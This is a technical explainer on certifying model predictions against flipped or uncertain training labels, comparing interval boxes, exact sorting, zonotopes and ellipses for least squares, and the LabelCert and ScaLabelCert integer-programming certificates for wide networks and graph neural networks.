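Let C = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ, so that the fitted parameters are θ = Cy. The matrix C depends only on the features and has one row per coefficient and one column per training example. Coefficient j is therefore a sum of the labels weighted by the entries of row j. A prediction is also a weighted sum of the labels, so the greedy rule that finds the extreme predictions also finds the exact minimum and maximum of each coefficient. The resulting d intervals, one per coefficient, form a box that contains every model the perturbation set can produce.

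Interval arithmetic then turns the box into a range of predictions. Multiplying an interval by a feature value multiplies both ends, and swaps them if the value is negative. Adding two intervals adds the lower ends together and the upper ends together. The method certifies the prediction if the whole range lies within the tolerance or, for a classifier, on one side of the cut-off.

Meyer and colleagues prove that no smaller box contains all the models. Each end of each interval comes from a model that training on some allowed label vector would produce, so a smaller box would leave out at least one of these models. The intervals are therefore as narrow as they can be, but the answer may still be loose.

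A case with two training examples shows why. Their features are (1, 1) and (1, −1), their labels are 3 and 4, and both labels may move by up to 1. The formula for θ reduces to

θ₁ = (y₁ + y₂)/2 and θ₂ = (y₁ − y₂)/2,

so the coefficients are (3.5, −0.5). For the test point x = (1, 1) the prediction is θ₁ + θ₂ = 3. The second label cancels out of that sum, which leaves the prediction equal to the first label, so its exact range is [2, 4].

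The box puts θ₁ in [2.5, 4.5] and θ₂ in [−1.5, 0.5]. Adding the two intervals gives [1, 5], which is twice as wide as the true interval. At a tolerance of 1.5, the exact method certifies the prediction but the box can't.

The prediction of 5 comes from the corner (4.5, 0.5), which no allowed labels can produce. It would require y₁ = θ₁ + θ₂ = 5 and y₂ = θ₁ − θ₂ = 4, but the first label can't exceed 4. θ₁ reaches its maximum of 4.5 only with the labels (4, 5), and θ₂ reaches its maximum of 0.5 only with (4, 3), so reaching both would require the second label to be 5 and 3 at once. The box includes this corner because it bounds each coefficient separately, ignoring that both depend on the same labels.

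The loss has a simple formula when every label may change, label i by up to rᵢ in either direction. Half the width of the range is

exact: Σᵢ rᵢ · |Σⱼ xⱼCⱼᵢ|  box: Σᵢ rᵢ · Σⱼ |xⱼCⱼᵢ|

where i runs over the labels and j over the coefficients. The box takes absolute values before adding up the coefficients, so a label's effects on different coefficients can no longer cancel. In the example the second label contributes |0.5 − 0.5| = 0 to the exact sum and 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 to the box, which accounts for the whole excess. The two columns of X are orthogonal here, so the problem doesn't require correlated features.

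The range of predictions a box allows also depends on how the features are coded. Černý and Rada (2011), in *On the Possibilistic Approach to Linear Regression with Rounded or Interval-Censored Data*, fit a straight line to 11 points whose labels are rounded to the nearest whole number, so each may be off by up to 0.5. The values of x run from −2 to 8. Their box puts the intercept in [1.56, 2.69] and the slope in [1.06, 1.34]. At x = 8, the prediction can move by 1.65 in either direction within this box, while the exact formula gives 0.77. Measuring x from its mean, which is 3, leaves the fitted line and the exact range unchanged. But the intercept then becomes the average label, which can be off by at most 0.5, and the box's figure at the original x = 8 drops to 1.18. At the original x = 0, the figure rises from 0.56 to 0.91. The theorem about the smallest box therefore holds for one choice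 of coordinates, and recoding the data can change which predictions the box certifies. Since both boxes are sound, an analyst can compute both and keep the narrower range.

The box has a further weakness when at most k labels may change. The greedy rule picks the k most damaging labels separately for each coefficient, and these labels may differ between coefficients. The box then includes combinations of coefficient values that would take far more than k label changes, up to k for every coefficient.

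### How much precision the box loses

Meyer and colleagues compared the two methods on models trained to be more robust at a loss of two percentage points of accuracy. The gap between the methods was large on MNIST 1/7, medium on Income and small on COMPAS. With the most accurate models the box did much worse. It certified no predictions on MNIST 1/7, although the exact method shows that 96.3% of them stay the same when 0.25% of the labels flip. Stronger regularisation helped both methods but helped the box more.

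The number of features probably explains much of the difference between datasets, because every extra coefficient adds another interval whose ties to the others the box discards. An MNIST image has 784 pixels. Meyer and colleagues tested the effect of features directly on artificial data, with 10% of the labels free to flip:

| Features | Robust predictions, exact (%) | Certified by the box (%) | Gap (points) |
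|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 79.1 | 60.2 | 18.9 |
| 4 | 76.4 | 45.5 | 30.9 |
| 5 | 74.7 | 31.7 | 43.0 |

Adding two features barely changes the true robustness, but the share of robust predictions that the box certifies falls from about three quarters to about two fifths.

The loss also depends on how many labels may be wrong, and it can increase suddenly. In Meyer and colleagues' 2023 experiments, the box still certified 90% of MNIST 1/7 predictions and over 60% of Income predictions at 1% label error. The exact rates in the 2022 paper, at the same reduction in accuracy, were 96.9% and 81.0%. At 2% label error, Meyer and colleagues describe a case in which 80% of predictions were robust but the box certified none. The box is therefore reasonable to use when label errors are rare.

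### How much time it saves

Meyer and colleagues timed both methods on a 2020 laptop. The table gives seconds.

| Test points | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, exact | 5.25 | 44.90 | 442.47 |
| Income, box | 4.79 | 6.33 | 22.02 |
| COMPAS, exact | 1.07 | 6.49 | 51.04 |
| COMPAS, box | 2.32 | 2.44 | 10.90 |
| MNIST 1/7, exact | 4.05 | 24.78 | 448.50 |
| MNIST 1/7, box | 3.83 | 5.99 | 24.33 |

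A straight line through the last two Income columns separates the fixed cost from the cost per test point. For N test points, the times in seconds are roughly

exact: 0.7 + 0.0442 N  box: 4.6 + 0.0017 N

For 100 test points, the lines give 5.1 seconds for the exact method and 4.8 for the box, close to the measured 5.25 and 4.79. The lines cross at about 90 points, below which the exact method is faster as well as more precise. Over many queries, the fixed time becomes negligible and the box is about 25 times faster. A million applications would take the exact method a little over 12 hours and the box about half an hour.

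Meyer and colleagues remark that the exact method scales linearly while the box stays within one order of magnitude. The box scales linearly too, but its fixed cost hides this until N reaches the thousands. (The exact times for MNIST 1/7 don't fit a line at all, since ten times as many points took 18 times as long.)

These figures should be compared with some caution because the two sets of runs did different work. The exact runs kept flipping labels until each prediction changed, which gives the true radius. The box runs flipped 200 labels, enough to bring the certified share to zero. The exact method might well be quicker than the table suggests for a user who only wants to know whether a prediction survives a fixed number of flips. When Meyer and colleagues repeated the Income measurements in 2023, the exact method took 37.2 seconds for 1,000 points and 383.5 seconds for 10,000, while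 the box took 6.8 and 30.7 seconds. Those times suggest that the box is closer to 14 times faster per query than 25 times.

Even in the slower case, the exact method takes 44 milliseconds per query, which is fast enough for a person waiting at a screen. Speed matters more when one machine has to handle hundreds of queries a second. The box is also easier to deploy because it consists of only 2d numbers. A bank could install those on a branch computer and leave the training data at head office, whereas the exact method needs the whole matrix C, which has one column for every training record.

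Because the box is sound, a system can also try it first, run the exact method only on the predictions the box fails to certify, and get the same answers as the exact method alone. If the box certified 60% of Income queries, the average time per query would be about 0.0017 + 0.4 × 0.0442 = 0.019 seconds, less than half that of the exact method. If the box certified none, the system would take only about 4% longer than the exact method.

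### Zonotopes

The box is loose because it does not record which labels moved each coefficient. A zonotope can record this, so it can be tighter. *Zono-Conformal Prediction* (2025) defines a zonotope by a centre and a list of vectors called generators. Each point is the centre plus a sum of the generators, each multiplied by its own number between −1 and 1, called an error term. Control engineers use zonotopes to track all the states a system might reach, because the image of a zonotope under a linear map is also a zonotope, so no approximation is needed.

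In the two-label example, write the uncertain labels as y₁ = 3 + e₁ and y₂ = 4 + e₂, with each error term between −1 and 1. The coefficients become

θ₁ = 3.5 + 0.5e₁ + 0.5e₂
θ₂ = −0.5 + 0.5e₁ − 0.5e₂

Both lines contain the same e₁ and e₂, so the set of models they describe is a diamond with corners at (4.5, −0.5), (2.5, −0.5), (3.5, 0.5) and (3.5, −1.5). It has half the area of the box and excludes the problematic corner (4.5, 0.5). For x = (1, 1), the prediction is θ₁ + θ₂ = 3 + e₁, because the e₂ terms cancel. Its exact range is [2, 4], so it is certified at a tolerance of 1.5.

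Černý and Rada prove that the set of possible least-squares models is exactly a zonotope when each label has its own interval and all labels may be wrong at once. The allowed label vectors form an n-dimensional box, which C maps linearly into the d-dimensional space of coefficients. Each label has one generator, which is its column of C multiplied by half the width of its interval.

The practical way to store this shape is as a list of generators. With 4 coefficients and 100 labels, the bounds that Černý and Rada cite allow up to 323,600 corners, and they remark that a full list could fill a thick book. The generators are enough to answer most questions. For example, we can use them in a linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, to check whether rounding could have produced a particular pair of coefficients. The box is not enough for that check,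 but it gives the exact range of each coefficient, which may be all that an economist interested in one treatment effect needs.

For predictions from uncertain labels, however, the zonotope adds little to sorting. The coefficient of eᵢ in the prediction is rᵢzᵢ, so passing a test point through the zonotope repeats the exact method's calculation of the weights z. The result is therefore exact, but it takes about as much computation as the exact method. The zonotope needs about d multiplications per doubtful label, while the box needs about 2d in total.

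The zonotope can also be looser than the box when the number of wrong labels is limited. Suppose that only one of the two labels in the example may change (k = 1), so each coefficient moves by at most 0.5. For the test point (1, 0) the prediction is θ₁, and the box gives [3, 4], which is exact. The zonotope still lets both labels change and gives [2.5, 4.5]. The box is exact for every test point in this example, because its four corners are the models produced by the four extreme single changes. On a dataset like Income, where any 1% of the labels may be wrong, an ordinary zonotope would have to let all 26,153 labels flip together and would be nearly useless.

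A constrained zonotope adds linear constraints on the error terms. *Data-driven Set-based Estimation of Polynomial Systems with Application to SIR Epidemics* (2021) uses constrained zonotopes for a different purpose. With symmetric intervals, one can require the absolute values of the error terms to sum to at most k. This admits some label vectors with more than k small changes, but it doesn't widen the range of any prediction, because a linear function reaches its maximum where k error terms are at their limits and the rest are zero. That maximum is the sum of the k largest effects, which is what the sorting method computes.

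### An ellipse as a compromise

Černý and Rada also describe an ellipse that encloses the zonotope. It rests on the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

Σ rᵢ|zᵢ| ≤ √n · √(Σ rᵢ²zᵢ²)

The left side is the exact half-width when all labels may change. The right side equals √(n · xᵀMx), where M = C · diag(r₁², …, rₙ²) · Cᵀ is a d × d matrix. An analyst can compute M once and discard the training data. Each query then takes about d² multiplications, regardless of n.

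In the two-label example, the ellipse is a circle of radius 1 around the original coefficients, and the prediction ranges over 3 ± 1.41. This range is wider than the exact one, but it certifies the prediction at a tolerance of 1.5, which the box did not. For the line through 11 points, the ellipse gives a half-width of 0.94 at x = 8, compared with 0.77 for the exact range and 1.18 for the better box.

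Applying the same inequality to only the k largest effects replaces √n with √k and gives a sound bound for at most k changes. This bound may be close if a few labels dominate a prediction, but it is ten times too large if all n labels have equal effects and k is 1% of n.

### When the features are uncertain too

Zonotopes are most useful when sorting isn't available, as with errors in the features. Zorro, a method by Zhu and colleagues, addresses this problem for ridge regression. The calculation multiplies uncertain features by each other and by coefficients. If both factors contain error terms, the product contains terms such as e₁e₂ or e₁², and the set of models is no longer a zonotope.

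Zorro first uses linearisation, which replaces each product of error terms with a new error term that ranges over the whole of [−1, 1]. The result still contains every possible model, but the link between each product and its original error terms is lost. Order reduction then limits the number of generators by merging many of them into a box. To lose less precision, it first changes to coordinates in which the shape is closer to a box. In the two-label example, rotating the axes by 45 degrees makes the diamond a square with sides parallel to the axes, so merging its generators would lose nothing.

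Applying these steps after every update of gradient descent can go wrong. Zhu and colleagues show a real case in which the zonotope keeps growing, although a bounded one containing all the best-fitting models exists. Their remedy is to solve directly for a zonotope that a further update would leave unchanged. They split it into three parts and compute them in order:

1. The centre is the ordinary ridge solution for the central values of the data.
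2. The generators tied to the data's own error terms come from one set of linear equations per error term.
3. The remainder, which holds the new error terms, is a box in the transformed coordinates, and d linear equations give the lengths of its sides.

If only the labels are uncertain, no products of error terms arise and the remainder can be zero. The result is the zonotope of Černý and Rada with a ridge penalty added, so Zorro is exact for labels that vary freely within their intervals.

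Zhu and colleagues compared Zorro with the box on two regression tasks, one on the fuel consumption of 392 cars and the other on the medical insurance charges of 1,338 people. They made the labels of some randomly chosen training examples uncertain, and counted a prediction as robust if its range was narrower than 5% of the label range for the cars and 0.8% for the insurance charges. Zorro consistently certified more predictions than the box. With wide label intervals, the box failed to certify most of the test data, while Zorro could still certify all of it.

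The result confirms how much precision the box can lose on real data, but the setting suits zonotopes because the doubtful labels are known and may all be wrong at once. The comparison also omits the exact method of Meyer and colleagues, which would have matched Zorro here without a zonotope.

There is no such shortcut for uncertain features. When Zhu and colleagues made the cars' weights uncertain, they certified fewer predictions than with uncertain labels of similar width. They attributed this mainly to linearisation, but without an exact answer for the same predictions, we can't tell how much of the drop comes from predictions that really could change. In a separate test, they trained on every possible dataset and compared the resulting range of test losses with Zorro's. The two ranges agreed closely when the intervals were narrow and differed more as the intervals widened. The number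 of features made no visible difference.

Some looseness may be unavoidable when the features are intervals too. Černý, Antoch and Hladík proved in a 2013 paper (abstract in *Milan Hladík's Publications*) that even basic questions about the set of least-squares models are then intractable unless P = NP.

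## Exact certification of wide neural networks by integer programming

Sorting gives exact answers for least squares because each prediction is a weighted sum of the labels, and the weights don't depend on the labels. Neural networks trained to classify don't usually work this way, because changing one label can change how much the others count. LabelCert, a method by Sabanayagam and colleagues, can still compute the exact worst case for networks of infinite width. It uses the fact that such a network, once trained, gives the same outputs as a support vector machine, an older and much simpler classifier. This lets them write both the training and the search for harmful labels as a single mixed-integer program that standard software can solve.

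### Support vector machines

A support vector machine gives each input x a score f(x) and predicts the class from its sign, with the two labels coded as −1 and 1. The product yᵢf(xᵢ) is the margin of training example i. It is positive if the machine classifies the example correctly, and larger if it does so with room to spare. Training penalises every example whose margin is below 1, using the hinge loss

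max(0, 1 − yᵢf(xᵢ)).

The machine minimises C times the sum of these losses plus half the squared length of its parameter vector. A large C makes it fit the labels closely, and a small C keeps the parameters small. The trained score has the form

f(x) = Σ yᵢαᵢQ(x, xᵢ), with 0 ≤ αᵢ ≤ C.

Here Q is the kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are, and αᵢ is the coefficient of training example i. An example with a margin above 1 has a coefficient of 0, so it does not affect the score. An example with a margin below 1 has the maximum coefficient C, and one with a margin of exactly 1 can have any coefficient from 0 to C.

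The formula weights the labels by coefficients that also depend on the labels. Suppose there are three training examples, all with label 1, and C = 3. Each has similarity 1 to itself, examples 2 and 3 have similarity 0.5 to each other, and example 1 has similarity 0 to the other two. Training gives the coefficients (1, 0.67, 0.67). A test point whose similarities to the three examples are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 then has a score of 0.77, so its class is 1.

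Flipping the third label changes the class. Examples 2 and 3 are similar and now have opposite labels, so training has to raise both coefficients to 2 to separate them, and the score becomes 0.3 + 0.4 − 1.0 = −0.30. If the coefficients had stayed the same, the score would have fallen only to 0.10 and the class would not have changed. Sorting the labels by their original effects would therefore lead to the wrong conclusion that this prediction is robust to one flip.

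### Why a very wide network behaves like one

The neural tangent kernel, or NTK, measures how strongly training on one input affects a network's output at another. For inputs x and x′, it is the product of the two outputs' derivatives with respect to each parameter, summed over all parameters and averaged over the random starting parameters. If the value is large, a small training step that raises the output at x′ also raises it at x.

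In an ordinary network these derivatives change as the parameters move, so the similarity between two inputs changes during training. In a wide network each parameter needs to move only a little, and the kernel barely changes. In the limit of infinite width it stays constant. Researchers already knew that an infinitely wide network trained on squared error behaves like kernel regression. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *On the Equivalence between Neural Network and Support Vector Machine*, extended the result to the soft-margin loss, which combines the hinge loss with a penalty on the weights of the last layer. If gradient descent takes infinitely small steps, the output at any input x changes over time t according to

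df(x)/dt = −f(x) + C Σ yᵢQ(x, xᵢ), summed over the examples whose margin is below 1.

The sum comes from examples that the network doesn't yet classify by a large enough margin, and −f(x) comes from the penalty, which shrinks the output towards zero. A support vector machine with the NTK as its kernel follows the same equation under gradient descent, so if the two start with the same outputs, their outputs stay equal throughout training and they reach the same solution. Chen and colleagues compared them on 128 handwritten zeros and ones, using a three-layer network 10,000 units wide. The outputs agreed closely, and more closely as the network became wider.

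The labels don't affect the kernel, so an analyst certifying a network can compute the similarities once and then consider every possible set of labels without retraining.

### Turning training into constraints

Let m be the number of labelled examples, y their given labels and p the original score of the test point t. Sabanayagam and colleagues look for altered labels ỹ and coefficients α that minimise

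sign(p) · Σ ỹᵢαᵢQ(t, xᵢ)

subject to two conditions. The labels ỹ may differ from y in at most k places, and α must be what training on ỹ produces. If the minimum is above zero, no allowed label vector changes the class. If it isn't, the labels that attain it are a harmful vector. (A score of exactly zero counts as a change.)

The trouble lies in the second condition, because training is itself a minimisation. This makes the task a bilevel problem, with one optimisation inside another, and such problems are notoriously hard. LabelCert removes the inner one by replacing it with its optimality conditions, the equations and inequalities that any solution must satisfy. With two extra non-negative variables uᵢ and vᵢ for each example, they are

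ỹᵢ Σⱼ ỹⱼαⱼQ(xᵢ, xⱼ) − 1 = uᵢ − vᵢ
uᵢαᵢ = 0
vᵢ(C − αᵢ) = 0

The left side of the first line is the margin minus 1, so uᵢ is the amount by which an example exceeds a margin of 1 and vᵢ is the amount by which it falls short. The other two lines restate the rule that an example with an excess has a coefficient of 0 and one with a shortfall has a coefficient of C. Because the training problem is convex for every choice of labels, coefficients satisfy these conditions if and only if they solve it. Several sets of coefficients may solve the problem, but they all give the same score.

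What remains is a single optimisation problem, but its variables multiply each other, which a linear program can't handle. The product ỹᵢαᵢ appears in the score. LabelCert replaces it with a new variable zᵢ and adds the constraints

−αᵢ ≤ zᵢ ≤ αᵢ
αᵢ − C(1 − ỹᵢ) ≤ zᵢ ≤ C(1 + ỹᵢ) − αᵢ

If ỹᵢ = 1, the first line gives zᵢ ≤ αᵢ and the second gives zᵢ ≥ αᵢ, so zᵢ = αᵢ. If ỹᵢ = −1, the same reasoning gives zᵢ = −αᵢ. The margins also contain a product ỹᵢzⱼ for every pair of examples, and another m² variables replace these products in the same way.

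The substitution is exact only because a label has two possible values. An earlier method from the same group handles poisoned features, where the problem contains products of two continuous variables. Linear constraints can't represent such products exactly, so that method relaxes the problem and gives only approximate certificates.

The last obstacle is the pair of either-or conditions. To express uᵢαᵢ = 0, LabelCert adds a variable sᵢ that must be 0 or 1, together with a constant M:

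uᵢ ≤ M·sᵢ and αᵢ ≤ C(1 − sᵢ)

If sᵢ = 1 the coefficient must be 0, and if sᵢ = 0 the excess must be 0. A second binary variable, tᵢ, does the same for vᵢ. Errors in reformulating bilevel problems often come from constraints of this kind, known as big-M constraints. If M is smaller than some value that uᵢ can take, the constraint excludes some valid combinations of labels and trained model. The minimum may then rise above zero for a fragile prediction, so the certificate is no longer sound.

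Finding a safe M is usually difficult, but here the kernel provides one. Every zⱼ lies between −C and C, so no margin can exceed C Σⱼ |Q(xᵢ, xⱼ)| or fall below the negative of that sum. Subtracting 1 from the sum gives a large enough M for uᵢ, and adding 1 gives one for vᵢ. In the example with three training points, these constants are 2 and 4 for the first point and 3.5 and 5.5 for the others. (When C is so small that the sum is at most 1 for every example, all coefficients equal C whatever the labels, and Mohgaonkar and colleagues use this to avoid integer programming altogether.)

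The finished program has 3m binary variables, with a label, an sᵢ and a tᵢ for each labelled example. The example with three training points therefore has nine, and its minimum at k = 1 is −0.30, reached by flipping the third label. The certificate is exact because none of the steps adds or removes a possible combination of labels and trained scores. The optimality conditions describe the trained model precisely, the linear constraints reproduce each product, and the constants are large enough not to exclude any solution.

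### One attack on the whole test set

The collective version uses the same constraints but counts how many test predictions one label vector can change. Each test point t gets a binary variable cₜ, which is 1 if its class changes, and the program maximises the sum of these variables. To link cₜ to the test point's new score pₜ, let Hₜ = C Σᵢ |Q(t, xᵢ)|, which is the largest size the score can have. If the original score was positive, the constraints are

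pₜ ≤ Hₜ(1 − cₜ) and pₜ ≥ −Hₜcₜ.

Setting cₜ = 1 forces the new score to be zero or negative, and setting cₜ = 0 forces it to be zero or positive. These signs are reversed if the original score is negative. All test points share the same altered labels and the same coefficients.

This adds one binary variable per test point. With 20 labels and 50 test points, the program has 110 binary variables, compared with 60 for a sample-wise certificate.

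### Results on graphs

Sabanayagam and colleagues tested LabelCert on graph neural networks. These networks classify the nodes of a graph, such as scientific papers linked by citations, by combining each node's features with those of its neighbours. The task suits an integer program because usually only a few nodes have labels. The two-class version of Cora-ML has 1,245 papers, but only 10 in each class have labels for training. The other datasets also have 10 labels per class, except the citation network Citeseer, which has 20.

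They compared seven graph networks with an ordinary one. GCN, a graph convolutional network, averages over neighbours in each layer. SGC is a GCN without the nonlinear step, and GCN Skip-α and GCN Skip-PC add connections that bypass layers. APPNP spreads information through the graph much as PageRank, the algorithm behind Google's early search results, does. GIN and GraphSAGE combine neighbours' features in other ways. The ordinary network, an MLP (multilayer perceptron), ignores the graph's links.

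The table gives the percentage of predictions on two-class Cora-ML that remain unchanged under the worst single label vector, averaged over five runs with 50 test papers each. The percentage includes stable predictions whether or not they are correct.

| Labels flipped, out of 20 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 86.4 | 55.6 | 46.8 | 43.6 | 43.6 | 41.6 | 8.4 |
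| SGC | 88.8 | 63.2 | 49.6 | 46.0 | 45.2 | 42.0 | 8.4 |
| APPNP | 89.6 | 62.4 | 45.6 | 42.8 | 42.0 | 38.8 | 0.4 |
| GIN | 81.6 | 61.6 | 44.8 | 38.0 | 36.8 | 33.6 | 13.2 |
| GraphSAGE | 80.4 | 56.8 | 48.4 | 45.2 | 42.4 | 37.6 | 12.0 |
| GCN Skip-α | 85.2 | 57.2 | 47.6 | 44.4 | 43.6 | 41.2 | 9.2 |
| GCN Skip-PC | 84.4 | 58.0 | 49.2 | 45.2 | 43.6 | 39.2 | 10.4 |
| MLP | 66.0 | 44.0 | 40.0 | 38.8 | 37.6 | 34.4 | 17.2 |

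On the same data, sample-wise certified accuracy at one label flip is 79.1% for APPNP, 52.8% for GraphSAGE and 22.7% for the MLP. It reaches zero for every graph network at four flips, where the collective certificate still covers over 40% of predictions for every network except GIN and the MLP, which come close to 40%.

Sabanayagam and colleagues found that no architecture is the most robust in every setting. Because the certificates are exact, none of the differences between architectures comes from a looser proof. APPNP is the most robust on Cora-ML when one label can flip. On the two-class version of Citeseer, GCN Skip-PC leads when 5% of the labels can flip, keeping 81.2% of its predictions under the collective certificate, against 65.6% for GCN. On artificial graphs of 200 nodes, SGC keeps 82.3% of its predictions when three labels flip, and GCN keeps 48.0%. The most robust network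 can also depend on the certificate. With two flips on Cora-ML, it is APPNP under the sample-wise certificate and SGC under the collective one.

SGC ranks above GCN on average, so removing the nonlinear step seems to help. Extra layers usually reduce robustness, even with skip connections. The MLP does worst when few labels flip, and giving a network more information from the graph generally makes it more robust up to medium budgets. But with half of the labels flipped, the MLP has the highest share of surviving predictions on Cora-ML, Citeseer and the artificial graphs, although that share is below a fifth.

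Exact certification doesn't remove sampling noise. With two flips on Cora-ML, SGC leads GCN by 7.6 percentage points, but the standard deviation across the five runs is 9.2 points for SGC and 10.7 for GCN. I would not draw strong conclusions from the order of networks this close, but the 34-point gap on the artificial graphs is hard to attribute to chance.

The ranked networks also differ in C as well as architecture, because Sabanayagam and colleagues chose C separately for each network by cross-validation. On two-class Citeseer, C was 0.075 for GCN Skip-PC and 0.75 for GCN with the same normalisation. Mohgaonkar and colleagues point out that a smaller C makes a support vector machine more robust to label noise. The kernels differ in scale, so the two values aren't directly comparable, but part of the advantage of GCN Skip-PC may come from stronger regularisation.

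### The plateau

In most rows of the table, the share of surviving predictions falls steeply up to three flips, barely changes between three and six, and collapses by ten. For SGC, the share falls by 25.6 percentage points from one flip to two, but by only 0.8 from four to five. Sabanayagam and colleagues did not expect this plateau and report that no one had observed it before. It is clearest on Polblogs, a graph of political blogs, where 42.4% of GCN's predictions survive when 10% of the labels flip, 42.0% at every budget from 15% to 30%, and 4.4% at 50%. On the other real graphs, the plateau is weaker or depends on the neural network.

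They don't know what causes the plateau. Making the artificial graphs denser can produce one, but the links can't be the whole explanation. The MLP ignores the links, and its share also stays almost constant between three and four flips on those graphs. The plateau also appears with 20 labels per class instead of 10.

The plateau may arise because a few flips are enough to make the model predict the same class for nearly every node. That would change almost all the predictions of one class and none of the other, leaving somewhat under half of all predictions unchanged, which fits the level of the plateau. Further flips in the same direction would then achieve nothing, and the adversary would need many more to reverse both classes at once. An easy test would be to check whether the unchanged predictions all belong to one class.

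### More than two classes

For K classes, LabelCert trains one support vector machine per class to separate that class from the rest, and predicts the class with the highest score. The exact program then needs 3Km + K − 1 binary variables, or 2,165 for Citeseer, which has six classes and 120 labels.

Sabanayagam and colleagues also offer a relaxed version that solves a separate two-class program for each class. It finds the lowest possible score for the predicted class and the highest possible score for each other class, and certifies the prediction if the lowest score is still above all the others. This is sound but, like the box around a linear model, approximate, because each score has its own worst label vector and a single vector might not produce all of these scores.

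In practice the loss was tiny. The table gives the certified accuracy on Citeseer in per cent.

| Network | No flips | 1 flip, exact | 1 flip, relaxed | 2 flips, exact | 2 flips, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 66.0 | 10.7 | 10.7 | 0 | 0 |
| SGC | 65.3 | 35.3 | 34.7 | 9.3 | 8.7 |
| GCN Skip-α | 63.3 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| GCN Skip-PC | 66.7 | 20.3 | 20.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Sabanayagam and colleagues suspect that the best attack simply moves labels from the predicted class to the runner-up. If so, the adversary gains little from being able to attack the remaining classes separately.

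However, the comparison covers only Citeseer, a favourable dataset on which the networks used C = 0.0001. On the full Cora-ML, with seven classes and values of C about 30 to 40 times larger, the exact program didn't finish in a reasonable time, so no one knows how much precision the relaxed version loses there. A single wrong label out of 120, chosen separately for each test point, reduces the certified accuracy of GCN from 66% to 10.7%, which also shows how fragile these models are.

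### Running time and scale

Integer-programming software fixes some of the binary variables, bounds the best result that any setting of the others could achieve, and discards all those settings if the bound is no better than a solution it already has. The number of combinations it can skip this way depends on the problem, and in the worst case the running time still grows exponentially with the number of labels.

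A sample-wise certificate on the two-class graphs took a few seconds to a few minutes. The exact program for all six classes of Citeseer took 1 to 30 minutes per test point, and the relaxed one for Cora-ML averaged about 20 minutes, with rare cases of up to six hours. The collective program for two-class Cora-ML averaged 4.2 hours and occasionally ran for three days, using 1 to 25 GB of memory.

For such small label sets, integer programming may not be the fastest exact method. Twenty two-class labels have only 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible settings. If training a support vector machine on 20 examples takes a millisecond, trying them all takes about 17 minutes, although Sabanayagam and colleagues call exhaustive search infeasible beyond one or two flips. The results give both the sample-wise and the collective answer for every budget. This advantage disappears quickly as labels are added. The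 search would take about 28 hours with 40 labels and up to 8 flips, and about 58 years with 60 labels and up to 12 flips.

Mohgaonkar and colleagues put the practical limit of LabelCert at a few hundred labelled examples. This is enough for many graph problems, where unlabelled nodes add no label variables, but far too few for standard image datasets with tens of thousands of labels.

### Networks of finite width

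Sabanayagam and colleagues cite an error bound of order (ln w)/√w for real networks, where w is the width of the narrowest layer. The bound holds with probability 1 − exp(−Ω(w)), where Ω(w) grows at least in proportion to w. As w increases, the bound shrinks much more slowly than the chance that it fails. The value of (ln w)/√w is about 0.22 at a width of 1,000, 0.09 at 10,000 and 0.014 at a million.

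These numbers give the errors only up to a constant factor, which no one has calculated and which can be large. In the version that Sabanayagam and colleagues derive in their appendix, the constant grows as R⁴ for one hidden layer and R¹³ for four, where R is the distance the parameters travel during training. The appendix also gives the rate as (ln w)/w, which disagrees with the main text; the slower rate is safer to rely on. The theory also has a gap, because the finite-width theorem of Chen and colleagues assumes a smooth loss and the hinge loss has a corner at a margin of 1.

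If the error were known to be at most δ for every allowed label vector, an analyst could certify a finite network whenever the program's minimum exceeded δ. The certificate would be sound with high probability but not exact, because a minimum between 0 and δ would be inconclusive. Without a value for δ, a positive minimum is good evidence that a wide network's prediction is robust, but not a proof for any particular network.

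LabelCert is the first exact certificate for neural networks against poisoned labels, though it is exact only for wide networks. *From Vulnerable to Verified* (2025), a summary from MCML, the Munich research centre to which several of LabelCert's developers belong, overstates this by calling the method the first provable defence against label poisoning in deep learning. LabelCert measures a model's robustness without improving it, and approximate certificates for ensembles of neural networks already existed.

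The infinite-width assumption isn't needed when the deployed model is itself a support vector machine. The integer program then describes that model directly, so its answer is exact. LabelCert accepts any kernel, and Sabanayagam and colleagues also ran it with a linear one. For finite networks, an alternative that avoids the assumption is to encode the individual steps of gradient descent in an integer program.

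## When exact certification of wide networks becomes fast

LabelCert needs an integer program because every altered label vector gives the support vector machine different coefficients, so it must search over labels and coefficients together. ScaLabelCert, which Mohgaonkar and colleagues presented in April 2026, regularises the machine so strongly that the coefficients are the same for every label vector. The prediction is then a weighted sum of the labels, as in least squares, and sorting gives the exact answer. Sabanayagam and colleagues mostly certified models with 20 to 120 labels, whereas ScaLabelCert works with all 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes.

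### When labels stop affecting the coefficients

The setting C is the largest value a coefficient αᵢ can take. Each training example has a row sum, which is the sum of the absolute values of its similarities to all the training examples, including itself. If C times the largest row sum is at most 1, every coefficient equals C, whatever the labels are.

The proof needs only a derivative. Training chooses coefficients between 0 and C that minimise

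½ Σᵢ Σⱼ yᵢyⱼαᵢαⱼQ(xᵢ, xⱼ) − Σᵢ αᵢ

The derivative with respect to αᵢ satisfies

Σⱼ yᵢyⱼαⱼQ(xᵢ, xⱼ) − 1 ≤ C Σⱼ |Q(xᵢ, xⱼ)| − 1 ≤ 0

The first inequality holds because yᵢyⱼ is either 1 or −1 and αⱼ is at most C. The second holds by the assumption about the row sums. Raising a coefficient therefore never increases the objective, whatever values the other coefficients have, so setting them all to C minimizes it. The labels affect only the signs of the terms, and the bound uses absolute values, so the same solution is optimal for all 2ⁿ label vectors.

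The sum in the derivative is the margin of example i. Strong regularisation keeps every margin at or below 1, so no coefficient falls below C. In the three-example case from the previous section, the row sums are 1, 1.5 and 1.5, so the theorem applies when C is at most 2/3. That case used C = 3, which is why flipping the third label changed the coefficients.

The condition can't be loosened if it has to cover every label vector. If some row sum is larger than 1/C, some labels make every term in that row positive, and setting all the coefficients to C is then no longer optimal. But certifying against only k flips could allow a somewhat larger C, because it is enough that no margin exceeds 1 for the label vectors in the perturbation set.

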